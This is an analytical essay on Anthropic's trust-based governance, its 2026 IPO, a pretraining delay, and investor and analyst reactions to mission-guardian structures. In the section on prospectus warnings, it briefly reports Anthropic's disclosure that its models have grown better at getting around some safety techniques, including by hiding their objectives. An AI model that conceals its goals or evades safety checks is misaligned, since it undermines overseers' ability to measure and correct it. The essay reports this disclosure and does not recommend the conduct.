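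According to Sharma, Anthropic tells investors in the filing that safety assessments may lead it to delay a model's release, restrict access to it or keep it from general use. A decision to delay pretraining is different because there is no model yet to test. Amodei also presented that decision as part of pacing the frontier, which Mowshowitz understood Anthropic would not do alone.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. A six-week wait is compatible with both statements. It is short enough to leave the business plan intact, but longer than a buyer would have expected from the filing.

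The delay is also only a moderate test of the argument that guardians give way to commercial pressure, because Anthropic was not short of money. It had $131 billion on hand before its public offering, according to Mowshowitz, and no investor could threaten to withhold the next round. But it also had close rivals and roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power, which gave it a strong reason to keep its sales growing.

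### Companies without Anthropic's structure

If independent oversight bodies were the main reason for caution, companies without them should be noticeably less cautious. Google DeepMind is a useful comparison because no body outside Google's ownership has power over its decisions, even though its founders worried about who would control AI. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the founders had spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, of a kind that nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google turned them down.

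Elon Musk's xAI moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI. Musk registered it in Nevada as a benefit corporation in 2023. CNBC reported in August 2025 that the company had dropped this status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. The public apparently took more than a year to notice, which suggests the status had few visible effects on the company's decisions.

SpaceX, also run by Musk, later absorbed xAI. Gadinis contrasts Anthropic's filing with the SpaceX prospectus, which described the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes of xAI's chatbot, Grok, as giving users more flexibility and control. He attributes much of the difference to the companies' business models. xAI relies heavily on advertising, so it earns more when people spend longer talking to a less constrained chatbot. Anthropic has promised to keep advertising out of Claude, and its corporate customers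 want a predictable product. A company that sells predictable AI to banks might therefore restrain its chatbot whatever its legal structure.

Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati founded Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, respectively, after leaving OpenAI. Neither company has guardians, but that probably doesn't mean the founders are indifferent to safety. Sutskever had seen OpenAI's board use its powers and fail. When he launched Safe Superintelligence in 2024, he said it would work only on safe superintelligence and would shield that work from short-term commercial pressure. He is relying on his choice of product and investors for the protection that Anthropic's founders expect from a trust.

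Sutskever also commented in support of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies. They asked the American government to support international work on ways to slow the automated development of AI, and described the intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone. When Amodei called for the industry to slow down in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all agreed in public within a day, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Their companies have very different structures. However, agreeing in public required little of them, while Anthropic lost at least some time and staff because of its delay.

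OpenAI has also stopped training a model. Altman said a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, forced the pause (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Any sensible board would probably stop training after a serious security failure, so we can learn little about OpenAI's guardians from the pause. Anthropic acted without an incident, which is better evidence of caution.

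Independent ratings are only weak evidence that legal structure makes AI companies safer. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and xAI a D. The two companies with mission guardians scored higher than the other two, but this is only a correlation, and part of it is built into the index, which grades companies on governance as well as on their safety work. The institute also published these grades two months before Anthropic's trust gained the right to elect four of seven directors, so that power can't explain Anthropic's grade. The difference between a C+ and a C is also too small to show that DeepMind would have been safer if Google had given its founders what they wanted.

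### Founders choose both the structure and the decisions

The main difficulty is that the people who created Anthropic's structure still run the company. They gave up some control over the board because they were worried about AI, and they may have delayed the model for the same reason. The trust and the delay would then share a cause, and the trust may not have influenced the delay.

The overlap extends to the trustees, since Anthropic's board picked the first ones. Kahn reports that in August 2026 one trustee, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. A trustee willing to join management presumably agrees with it about a good deal. If the trustees and executives want the same things, the trustees' approval of a delay is not evidence of who persuaded whom.

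The trust's power over the board is also less independent of the founders than its four seats suggest. Ortutay (2026) explains in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that one of those seats also needs approval from the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. The trust's side could therefore outvote the founders only with the vote of a director acceptable to them.

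Costly safety decisions may also bring commercial benefits that outsiders can't see. Amodei writes that many people have joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. If a delay helps to recruit or keep a few exceptional researchers, it might pay for itself. Employees, who can pressure a board to put profit first, can also make a safety commitment harder to abandon.

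Some of Anthropic's choices may not have been voluntary. Mowshowitz thinks other legitimate considerations forced several of the choices on Amodei's list, in ways not always obvious to the public. Government pressure can be just as decisive. Parekh recalls that in June 2026 the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. That delay did not require any action by a trustee or director.

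The structure may still be useful. The founders may have been willing to announce a delay eleven days after listing partly because no investor could remove them for it. But their special share gives them that protection in general votes, and the trust adds to it. An ordinary company whose founders held 50.1% of the votes could have done the same.

Mission guardians may also have their largest effect before anyone disagrees. Executives who expect the trustees to object to a reckless plan may never propose one, so the record would contain no conflict. This effect is hard to detect because the record would look the same if the trustees never objected to anything.

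### Evidence that could separate them

The most useful evidence would be a recorded disagreement that the trust's directors won, such as a case where the founders wanted to release a model, the trust's directors voted to wait, and the company waited. The invented numbers below illustrate why this would be much more informative than another announcement by the chief executive. The calculation starts from an even chance that the trust makes a real difference and updates it using Bayes' rule.

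| What observers learn | Chance of this if the trust matters | Chance if only the founders matter | Updated chance that the trust matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chief executive announces a six-week delay | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| A year passes with no recorded disagreement | 80% | 95% | 46% |
| The trust's directors outvote the founders and delay a release | 10% | 0.5% | 95% |

An announced delay is very weak evidence that the trust affects decisions, because cautious founders would often announce one even without a trust. A quiet year is slight evidence against an effect. If the trust prevailed over the founders, that would be much stronger evidence, because it would be very hard to explain otherwise, though it would be rare even if the trust mattered.

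If the trustees refused to approve a Risk Report and management then changed its plans, that would be nearly as good evidence. The policy's approval rule lets the trustees refuse without a fight over board seats. But the rule applies only when Anthropic wants to go ahead, and only on some grounds. Amodei did not need the trustees' approval under the rule to delay pretraining, so the fact that his announcement did not mention them is only weak evidence that they had no influence.

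Sharma suggests that boards ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. Records of that exercise would also show whether the directors had set aside money for precautions before they knew which AI model would need them, and whether the trust's directors had asked for more money than management proposed.

A better comparison may be possible later, because the founders' special share will disappear once enough of them have left, while the trust will remain. If Anthropic kept making expensive safety decisions under new executives and directors whom the trust had chosen, the founders' personal caution would no longer be enough to explain those decisions. The trust may be most valuable in that period, in which case the decisions of 2026 are a poor test of it.

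Outsiders may not learn about a disagreement if one occurs. Stokel-Walker reports that the prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told him he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with commentary from the trust, and Anthropic plans to publish such a report every year. The trustees could use their commentary to say when they had objected to a decision and what happened next.

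Litigation is the other likely source of evidence. Much of what the public knows about OpenAI's 2023 board came from sworn testimony in a lawsuit that Musk lost. Most investors would find it difficult to sue to enforce Anthropic's trust agreement. Sharma found that they must hold at least 10% of certain voting shares for a year and keep them until the case ends. Suing over the directors' balancing duty requires only $2 million of stock now that Anthropic is listed, so that kind of suit is more likely to bring board minutes before a court.

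## How prospectuses, contracts and analysts treat governance risk

An investor who thinks a board has struck the wrong balance between profit and mission can sue or sell, but objecting before buying is usually cheaper. Any buyer can read the company's warnings and consult analysts, and a large one can also bargain over terms. Buyers might conclude that the shares are worth less because of who controls the company and how, a reduction called a governance discount.

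### What Anthropic told buyers

Anthropic called its governance structure "novel" on the cover of its prospectus and directed readers to a separate group of risk factors about it. The cover also disclosed that directors must balance three interests, that a trust generally elects most of them, and that the founders can outvote all other shareholders on general matters through a single share. It described the trust rather mildly, as a way to help ensure that Anthropic "responsibly balances its goals".

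The warnings about AI itself are much stronger. Anthropic spent about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in its S-1 on threats to its business, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company warned that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside Anthropic share this concern. It also said that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline.

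The company also warned about political backlash. It said its dispute with the Pentagon could do it "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. A decision that fits the mission can therefore cost investors money because of how customers outside the dispute react. Nolan also lists possible nationalisation and Dario Amodei's reputation as risks.

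Nolan calls these perhaps the wildest risk disclosures from any company about to go public. Mowshowitz complains that in the same filing Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an everyday problem, and tries to sound like a normal company. They judge the filing by different standards, since it is extraordinary for a prospectus but mild compared with Amodei's public estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity.

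The risk that AI kills everyone should have little effect on what an investor pays for Anthropic's shares. The shares would be worthless, but so would government bonds and every other investment, so a buyer has no reason to mark down Anthropic in particular. The risk of a smaller disaster that would ruin Anthropic but leave the rest of the economy intact should affect the price far more.

Prospectuses describe harm to the public mainly as a possible cost to the company. Chakravorti (2026) makes this complaint in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* and asks Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the costs to everyone else. In the invented example of the three-month testing delay, a disaster would cost outsiders $100 billion and the company $10 billion, and a prospectus written for stockholders needs to explain the company's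 loss.

Anthropic warned that a catastrophe could exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover. Claims could then consume the company's assets, but stockholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. If the harm exceeded everything Anthropic owned, the victims would bear the rest.

Chakravorti, who keeps a register of 103 AI risks with Oxfam, notes that Anthropic's prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of workers' skills. Some of his examples, such as a Dutch fraud algorithm that wrongly flagged people, involve other organisations' systems, so their absence from the prospectus is unsurprising. His more damaging criticism is that the company's public benefit disclosures describe effort rather than results, although a PBC's report is the natural place to tell outsiders how its products have affected them.

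### Why warnings reveal little about beliefs

American securities rules require companies to describe the main factors that make their shares risky. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if a registration statement misstated an important fact or misled them by leaving one out. The company can be liable even for an innocent mistake, so its lawyers have much more reason to include a remote risk than to omit it. Specific warnings can also defeat a claim over an optimistic forecast, although the stronger protection that Congress gave forecasts in 1995 does not cover initial public offerings.

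Anthropic warned in its filing that safety assessments might delay a model's release, Sharma reported. If someone bought shares at $83 and the price fell to $75 after such a delay, they would struggle to claim that the company had hidden the possibility.

The same warning is weak evidence of what managers expect. Executives who put the chance of a disaster at 0.1% could sign almost the same text as executives who put it at 20%. A warning that the mission may reduce profits also does not show that directors will ever let it do so.

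Statements about the present reveal more than warnings about the future. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, over filings that described a privacy failure as only a possibility after the company had discovered one. A careful company therefore avoids describing something that has already happened as hypothetical. When Anthropic tells investors that its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, it is making a factual claim, and buyers of its shares could sue if the claim were false. Anthropic commits to much less when it warns that its measurements "may decline".

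The delay to pretraining raises a similar question. The registration statement took effect on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026), and Amodei revealed the delay twelve days later, writing that the company had "recently decided" on it. The general warnings probably cover the delay if management decided on it after the offering. If management had already decided, a buyer could argue that a warning about possible delays was not enough, but would still have to show that a six-week delay mattered to investors. The company could escape damages by proving that the omission had not caused the loss.

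Candid warnings also create legal risk. Chakravorti quotes Anthropic's warning that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". Someone who never agreed to the prospectus, such as an injured hospital patient, could cite it as proof that the company knew about the danger. The warnings that protect Anthropic from investors' lawsuits may therefore help other people sue it. This risk makes its blunter admissions slightly more credible, since a company that cared only about liability would have kept them vague.

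### OpenAI's warning and the campaign for a fuller one

OpenAI has not published a prospectus to compare with Anthropic's, but it warned investors in an earlier notice that it might never make a profit and that its duty to its mission came before any obligation to make one. It likened their investment to a donation and said it might be "difficult to know what role money will play" after the arrival of artificial general intelligence.

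Few investors seem to have taken the notice literally. In February 2024, outside investors bought employees' shares at an $80 billion valuation, which they would not have done if they had expected to lose their money. The notice gave the directors some legal protection, because it would have made it hard for an investor to sue them for neglecting profit. But that protection did not stop investors from helping to bring Sam Altman back in November 2023, since they could do so without suing.

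Some campaigners now want the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make OpenAI publicly disclose its governance risks. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the OpenAI Foundation's special shares would let it control the board even if it sold its entire 26% stake. It could then still impose a safety delay without bearing any of the financial cost. An investor who is reassured by the Foundation's stake therefore needs to know whether the Foundation can sell it.

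*OpenAI IPO治理风险巨大 投资者警惕非营利控制* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, summarises a letter to the SEC from EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than fifty nonprofits. The coalition asks for full disclosure of OpenAI's governance risks and their financial consequences. The article also mentions an investigation of OpenAI by California's attorney general and the risk that a court could order the company to transfer more shares to its charity, the OpenAI Foundation. At a valuation of $852 billion, each extra percentage point of ownership would move about $8.5 billion from other owners to the Foundation.

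The article is wrong that OpenAI would be the first listed company under a charity's control, because Hershey's charitable trust has controlled one for decades. It is also wrong that the restructuring lacked an independent valuation, because Delaware's attorney general hired Moelis to examine the transaction. Still, the coalition's request for fuller warnings is sensible. They would help buyers, and would make it harder for those buyers to complain later that the Foundation had put safety first.

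### Financing that depended on a new structure

Contracts are better evidence of investors' concerns than warnings are, because both sides give something up to agree on them. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The investors received notes that would convert into shares if, within two years, OpenAI became a more conventional for-profit company and removed its cap on their returns. The New York Times reported that the money would otherwise turn into debt, while other outlets reported that investors could ask for it back.

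Either remedy works somewhat like insurance. Suppose an investor put in $100 million and the restructuring failed. If the shares would have been worth only $60 million, a claim for repayment could save the investor up to $40 million, provided OpenAI could pay. If they would have been worth $160 million, the investor would prefer shares to repayment. The clause protects against a failed restructuring that also makes the business less valuable, so investors' discount for governance risk can't be calculated directly from it.

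The next deal made more money depend on OpenAI's restructuring. On 31 March 2025 SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion that valued OpenAI at $300 billion including the new money. SoftBank planned to supply $10 billion first and up to $30 billion later in the year. If OpenAI had not restructured by 31 December 2025, SoftBank could cut the total to $20 billion.

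OpenAI therefore stood to lose $20 billion, half of its largest funding round, if it kept its old structure. Its value would not have fallen by that amount, because SoftBank would also have received fewer shares. But OpenAI was spending heavily on computing power and would have felt the shortage quickly, so the deadline gave investors influence over the structure without a vote.

The terms OpenAI's investors eventually accepted are better evidence of their priorities. The 2025 restructuring removed the cap on profits but left the nonprofit in control of the board. SoftBank completed its investment that December. Apparently it could accept mission guardians once it had ordinary shares with uncapped returns. Perhaps it had always cared more about the cap than about who chose the board. But it had already invested billions, and by late 2025 competition to own part of OpenAI was intense, so its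 acceptance doesn't prove that it thought the guardians harmless.

Buyers in a public offering can't negotiate clauses like these. They can only buy at the offered price or decline, so they depend more on analysts.

### PitchBook's scorecard

PitchBook, a research company that Morningstar owns, tried to quantify governance before Anthropic published its prospectus. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, rated the business out of ten on five dimensions, which gave a weighted composite of 8.2.

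| Dimension | Weight | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue quality | 25% | 9.2 | 2.3 |
| Moat durability (how well it can hold off rivals) | 20% | 9.0 | 1.8 |
| Governance optionality | 20% | 8.0 | 1.6 |
| Capital efficiency | 20% | 6.5 | 1.3 |
| Compute independence | 15% | 8.0 | 1.2 |

Rolfes expected the governance score to be between 5.5 and 8.5 once the prospectus appeared, the widest of the five ranges. He wanted to know whether Anthropic's "conversion" was complete, whether special shares would give Dario and Daniela Amodei control, and whether the trust would keep its status. The first question is puzzling because Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation.

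At a 20% weight, a fall from 8.0 to 5.5 would lower the composite by 0.5, to 7.7. Rolfes also divided Anthropic's $965 billion valuation by its composite score of 8.2 to get $117.7 billion per point. At that rate, half a point is worth about $59 billion, or 6% of the valuation. A rise from 8.0 to 8.5 would add 0.1 to the composite, or about $12 billion.

Reporting the $59 billion as a governance discount would be a mistake, because the rate behind it is an average, which doesn't show how much the price would change if the score did. A ten-room house that sells for $1 million costs $100,000 per room, but bricking up one room might reduce its price by much more or much less than that. The $965 billion came from investors in a private funding round, and no one observed them paying less because of a low governance score.

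Valuation per point also varies widely among the companies Rolfes compares. The data company Databricks has the highest composite score, 8.9, but is valued at only $15.1 billion per point, so half a point would be worth about $7.6 billion. Half a point would be worth almost $89 billion at OpenAI, which scores just 4.8 and is valued at $177.5 billion per point. Rolfes concludes that the market must be mispricing either Anthropic or OpenAI. The difference could also arise because investors don't value companies according to his five dimensions and weights.

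Rolfes's own valuation scenarios suggest that governance is a secondary concern. They depend mainly on revenue and gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the product. If the margin fell below 35%, he would estimate Anthropic's fair value at $180 billion to $290 billion, at least $675 billion less than its valuation at the time. That difference is more than eleven times the $59 billion from the governance calculation, so an analyst with limited time would sensibly study computing costs before reading the trust agreement.

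Rolfes thought unclear governance could hurt the offering in one practical way, by prompting SEC questions that could add 60 to 90 days to the review. He expected the registration to take effect in October. It took effect in mid-November, but a delay of a few weeks could have had many causes besides governance.

Others expected the legal form itself to matter to buyers. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that PBC status "could cause some investors to discount the stock" and called it a bigger deal than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. That comparison seems backwards, because OpenAI's business is also a PBC and its charter goes further by telling directors to ignore profit on safety questions. Axios also suggested, more plausibly, that investors may pay attention to the status mainly when something like the Pentagon dispute reminds them of it.

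### Governance groups and proxy advisers

Shareholder organisations worry most about founders who can't be fired. The Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering*, a June 2026 letter to Elon Musk and the SpaceX board, objected to the company's plans. The council's members include funds that manage the retirement savings of millions of people. Chief Investment Officer's *Council of Institutional Investors Warns of SpaceX Governance Risk* reported that sixteen members joined the letter, which criticised Musk's extra votes and questioned the board's independence.

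The letter concerned a company without mission guardians. Open MIC's *Investor Brief* extended the argument to AI companies by asking whether OpenAI and Anthropic would follow SpaceX, where nobody can remove Musk as chief executive and chairman without his consent. Anthropic did so only partly, because the trust's directors can dismiss its chief executive. In this respect its mission guardians should reassure investors, who could not remove a failing chief executive themselves.

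Proxy advisers advise funds on how to vote at company meetings. In 2025, the two largest, Institutional Shareholder Services and Glass Lewis, had policies to generally oppose some or all directors at newly listed companies with unequal voting rights, unless the extra votes would expire within about seven years. Anthropic's founders' share would probably fail that standard because it could last for decades.

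Anthropic has not yet held an annual meeting as a listed company, so the advisers have had no chance to recommend votes against its directors. When it does, the founders and the trust will decide the result whatever the advisers recommend, but the advice could still persuade some funds to own fewer shares.

These objections rest on the principle that votes should go to the people who stand to lose money. With a stake of about 2%, Dario Amodei would lose about $20 million for every $1 billion that a bad decision cost stockholders. The trust would lose nothing, so its votes depart further from the principle than the founders' do. Governance groups have probably said less about trusts because they seldom encounter them, whereas they have spent years fighting founders' extra votes.

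Fried and Reiter's work has brought guardians to the attention of governance professionals. *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of 'self-appointed mission guardians'* (2026), an article about their paper in the trade publication Governance Intelligence, advises boards to define who has authority, how a dispute moves up the organisation, and whom directors answer to. This advice addresses the risk of a fight over control, which an expiry date on founders' votes would do little to prevent.

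### Pricing three different dangers

Governance can cost investors money in three ways, and an investor who asks only whether it is good or bad will mix them up. Directors may give up profit for the mission, founders may stay in charge after they have become bad at running the company, or a sudden fight over control may drive away staff, customers and suppliers, as nearly happened at OpenAI in 2023.

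The invented figures below show how an investor might price each danger at a company worth $1 trillion. The first row assumes that the delay costs $2.6 billion every year forever. Investors who want a 10% annual return would value those losses at ten times the yearly cost.

| Danger | Assumption | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Profit given up for the mission | One $2.6 billion delay each year | $26 billion |
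| Entrenched founders | 10% chance of losing a fifth of the company's value | $20 billion |
| Sudden conflict over control | 3% chance of losing half of its value | $15 billion |

The total is $61 billion, about 6% of the company's value. It is close to the figure from PitchBook's scorecard only by coincidence, and different assumptions could easily double or halve it.

An analyst can include the first loss in a sales forecast and check it against the company's record of delays. Entrenchment is harder to see while a company is growing, because founders who are doing well look the same as founders nobody can remove. Conflict seems even harder to see, judging by the twenty quiet years at Ben & Jerry's.

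A remedy for one danger can also make another worse. If investors could abolish a trust like Anthropic's, and with it the cost of delays and the risk of a fight over control, they would save $41 billion. But the trust is also the body that can remove failing founders. If abolishing it raised the chance of entrenchment from 10% to more than about 30%, investors would lose more than they gained. An investor who fears Anthropic's founders more than its trustees might reasonably pay extra for the trust.

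Clear rules about who decides could reduce the risk of conflict without removing anyone. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Stokel-Walker asked who can say no when profit and mission conflict. Sharma wants investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Investors could ask the company who can order a delay, who can reverse it, and how long they have to decide. If the chief executive and the trust's directors gave different answers, buyers would have more reason to worry about that disagreement than about most of the risks described in the 69,800 words of warnings.

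## What prices and experiments show about investors' reactions

Share prices show what investors will pay for a company with a mission guardian, whatever analysts think the guardian should cost them. Some commentators expect investors to pay less for a company with a mission structure. Supporters expect these structures to attract patient investors and trusting customers. A more cynical view is that investors ignore the structure as long as the company is growing fast.

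We can't tell from a price alone which of these claims is right, because a discount and a premium can cancel out. Suppose a share in an ordinary company is expected to be worth $110 in a year. Investors who want a 10% return will pay $100 for it now. If a mission lowers the expected value to $108, those investors will pay only about $98. But investors who like the mission enough to accept an 8% return will still pay $100. If they have enough money to buy every share, the price will stay at $100 and the mission will seem to cost nothing.

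### Anthropic's first weeks of trading

Anthropic sold shares in its IPO at $83 each, above its planned range of $70 to $78, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Private investors had valued it at $965 billion in May. The main offering raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). Additional shares sold by the underwriters brought the total to about $94 billion.

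The price then moved a lot. The table combines figures from *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (EconoTimes, 2026), *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026). The last row uses Fortune's report that the shares had recovered to about 45% above the offer price (*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...*, 2026).

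| Date in 2026 | Share price | Compared with the offer price |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | +34% |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17% |
| 20 November, during trading | about $86 | +4% |
| 24 November, lowest point | $75.61 | −9% |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | −1% |
| 4 December | about $120 | +45% |

Anthropic had the same trust, founders' share and balancing duty on all these dates, so its structure can't easily explain why the price changed. Other possible causes include a 2.3% fall in the Nasdaq Composite index on the day of Anthropic's debut. Sunil (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall below $83 IPO price as AI stock selloff deepens*, linked the later fall to a wider retreat from AI companies and to worries about valuations and infrastructure spending.

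The first-day rise is no more informative. American IPOs have risen by a little under 20% on their first day, on average, since 1980, so 17% is ordinary. The rise shows how far below what investors would pay the sellers set the offer price. If investors had disliked the trust, the underwriters would have noticed while collecting orders and set a lower price, and the shares could still have gained 17%.

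The offer price is evidence against the strongest version of the discount claim, which is that unusual governance would deter buyers, but it doesn't rule out a smaller discount. If governance reduced the price by 6%, the same shares would have sold for about $88 under an ordinary structure, and nobody can observe that price. SpaceX has no mission guardians, but it is a poor comparison because it also launches rockets and sells internet access.

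An unexpected change in Anthropic's structure, such as a court ruling that cancelled the trust's right to elect directors, would be a better test. Economists could run an event study of the ruling, adjusting for movements in other AI shares and the whole market. Even then, they would struggle to detect a moderate effect because the shares can move so much in a day. They lost more than 11% between their first close and the next day's trading, almost twice the hypothetical 6%.

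The closest event so far is Amodei's announcement on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. If the delay cost $0.8 billion in revenue, that would be about 0.05% of the company's value at the offer price, far too little to detect when the share price moves several percent a day. Investors might also have expected Anthropic to make similar sacrifices in future, but even the $26 billion cost of the hypothetical testing delay, repeated every year, would be less than 2% of the company's value. The shares rose by nearly half between 24 November and 4 December, so the announcement evidently caused no lasting panic, but the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed it.

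### What investors say they would buy

An experiment can hold the business constant and change only its legal form. In *Does Benefit Corporation Status Matter to Investors?*, Cooper and Weber (2021) came close to this by surveying 136 investors and 57 business students about ordinary companies and benefit corporations, a broader category that includes PBCs. Participants expected the benefit corporations to behave more responsibly in the future, even when both companies had the same current social responsibility rating. About a third preferred to invest in the benefit corporation when the ordinary company offered higher financial returns.

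This directly supports the claim that a mission can attract investors who accept less money. It also suggests that people treat a company's legal form as informative. Whether this preference would affect a share price depends on how much of the company these investors would have to buy. The third of investors who chose the benefit corporation in that comparison could easily own all of a small food company, but a company worth $1.5 trillion has to sell its shares to a much larger part of the market, including many of the two-thirds who did not choose the benefit corporation.

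People may also be more generous when answering a survey than when investing their savings. Participants were judging a duty to balance interests, which leaves investors in control of the board. They might have answered differently about a company whose directors they could not remove.

### Venture funds and smaller rounds

*The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Solomon, 2021) studied investors who had put real money into PBCs. From Delaware's official list of PBCs, the researchers found 295 that had received early-stage funding between 2013 and 2019, in 707 rounds worth more than $2.5 billion. The companies included MPower, the student lender in Cook's 2026 ruling.

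Most of the money came from conventional sources. The researchers could identify investors in about half of the rounds, and traditional venture capital firms were the largest group. Nine of the ten investors whose rounds had the largest total size were seeking ordinary profits. They included SoftBank and Thrive Capital, which later invested in OpenAI.

The researchers then compared PBCs with other companies that had received money from the same investors, leaving out wealthy individuals.

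| Stage of funding | Median round, PBCs | Median round, other companies | PBC round as share of the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator or incubator | $0.085 million | $0.12 million | 71% |
| Seed | $1.6 million | $1.82 million | 88% |
| Early venture capital | $4.52 million | $7.05 million | 64% |
| Later venture capital | $5 million | $21 million | 24% |

The gap remained when the researchers controlled for a company's age, industry, funding stage and year. In their fullest model, each doubling in round size was associated with about 15% lower odds that the company was a PBC. They suggest that investors may have limited their risk by committing less money to an unfamiliar legal form, although they acknowledge other explanations.

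Investors can put less money into a company without valuing it lower. An investor who pays $21 million for a fifth of a company values it at $105 million, and one who pays $5 million for a twentieth values it at nearly as much, $100 million. The study reports the amounts invested but not the fraction of each company the investors received, so it can't show that they demanded a discount. The later-stage figure is also based on only 75 PBC rounds. Those rounds may be smaller because founders who choose the form run businesses that need less capital, or because they prefer to sell a smaller share.

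This is therefore strong evidence against the idea that profit-seeking investors refuse to fund PBCs, but weak evidence that they pay less. Dorff and colleagues conclude that PBC status was probably a secondary factor in venture investors' decisions, which fits the claim that investors mostly ignore it. But the 707 rounds were a tiny part of a market with more than 50,000 venture investments, so investors who disliked the form could have funded other companies.

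### Veeva's vote and its share price

Veeva, which makes software for drug companies, was the first publicly traded company to convert into a PBC. Its shareholders had invested before the conversion and could have rejected it, but Veeva (2021) announced that 99% of voting shareholders had supported it.

The law firm Cooley (2021) noted that Veeva had about 15 million shares with ten votes each and 136 million with one. The ten-vote shares carried about 52% of the votes, too few to explain 99% approval on their own. If the 99% refers to votes and everyone voted, opponents had fewer than 3 million votes, equal to about 2% of the one-vote shares. Outside investors must have supported the change almost unanimously.

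Veeva's stockholders gave up very little control when they voted to make it a public benefit corporation (PBC). They still elected the directors, and an ordinary majority could turn Veeva back into a conventional corporation. At the same meeting they approved an end to the company's staggered board, which made its directors easier to replace. *The “Value” of a Public Benefit Corporation* (Fisch and Solomon, 2021) argues that, apart from the stated social purpose, the PBC form barely changes who controls a company. Investors may have good reason to ignore a change in directors' duties if they can still dismiss the directors. Anthropic's stockholders can't do that, so Veeva's vote is weak evidence of how investors regard a trust.

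Management also made a commercial argument to stockholders, saying that drug companies would rely on Veeva's systems for decades and would do so more confidently if Veeva had a legal commitment to its customers. According to ImpactAlpha's *A stock market test for stakeholder capitalism*, Veeva's top lawyer said that at least half of the large investors the company consulted supported the idea immediately. Most of the others supported it after hearing the reasons.

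Investors were much less enthusiastic when the idea came from outside management. In 2021 the advocacy group Shareholder Commons helped put similar proposals before 15 companies. At Yelp, the review site, only 11% voted in favour, and at eight others support was above 3%. The legal form was much the same in every case, so the difference probably reflects investors' trust in management and its business case more than a settled opinion about PBCs.

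Veeva's shares did badly after it became a PBC on 1 February 2021. Its annual report, filed in March (Veeva, 2026), compares $100 invested in the company the day before the change with the same amount invested in two stock market indexes.

| 31 January | Veeva | Application software index | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 2022 | $86 | $111 | $123 |
| 2023 | $62 | $90 | $113 |
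| 2024 | $75 | $136 | $137 |
| 2025 | $84 | $147 | $173 |
| 2026 | $74 | $125 | $201 |

The table is weak evidence that PBC status destroys value, because it leaves out the days on which a governance discount was most likely to appear. Investors knew about the conversion before the first date in the table. If they thought it would reduce profits, they should have marked down the shares when Veeva proposed it, or when the vote made it certain, rather than over the next three years.

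Veeva's share price was also hard to improve on, having risen fourteenfold between its listing in 2013 and June 2021. Over the last two years in the table, Veeva did slightly better than other software companies, and its annual profit rose from $526 million to $909 million. The share price of United Therapeutics, a drug company and Veeva customer that converted later in 2021, had more than doubled by the end of 2025, helped by good results from a drug trial. Its legal form is an unlikely explanation for that rise, and there is as much reason to doubt that legal form explains Veeva's losses.

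### Too few listed PBCs for an event study

There have been too few conversions and listings of public benefit corporations for researchers to average price changes across many of them instead of relying on one company. Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, found only 19 that had ever traded publicly, excluding shell companies created to buy other businesses. He compared each one's charter, but not its share price, with those of twenty ordinary corporations of similar size.

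With only 19 companies, researchers could easily miss even a large discount. If the yearly returns of small listed companies typically differ from their peers' by 50 percentage points in either direction, researchers would need an average gap of about 32 points to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Returns over the few days around an announcement vary less, but most of these companies were already PBCs when they listed, so researchers have no conversion announcement to study for them.

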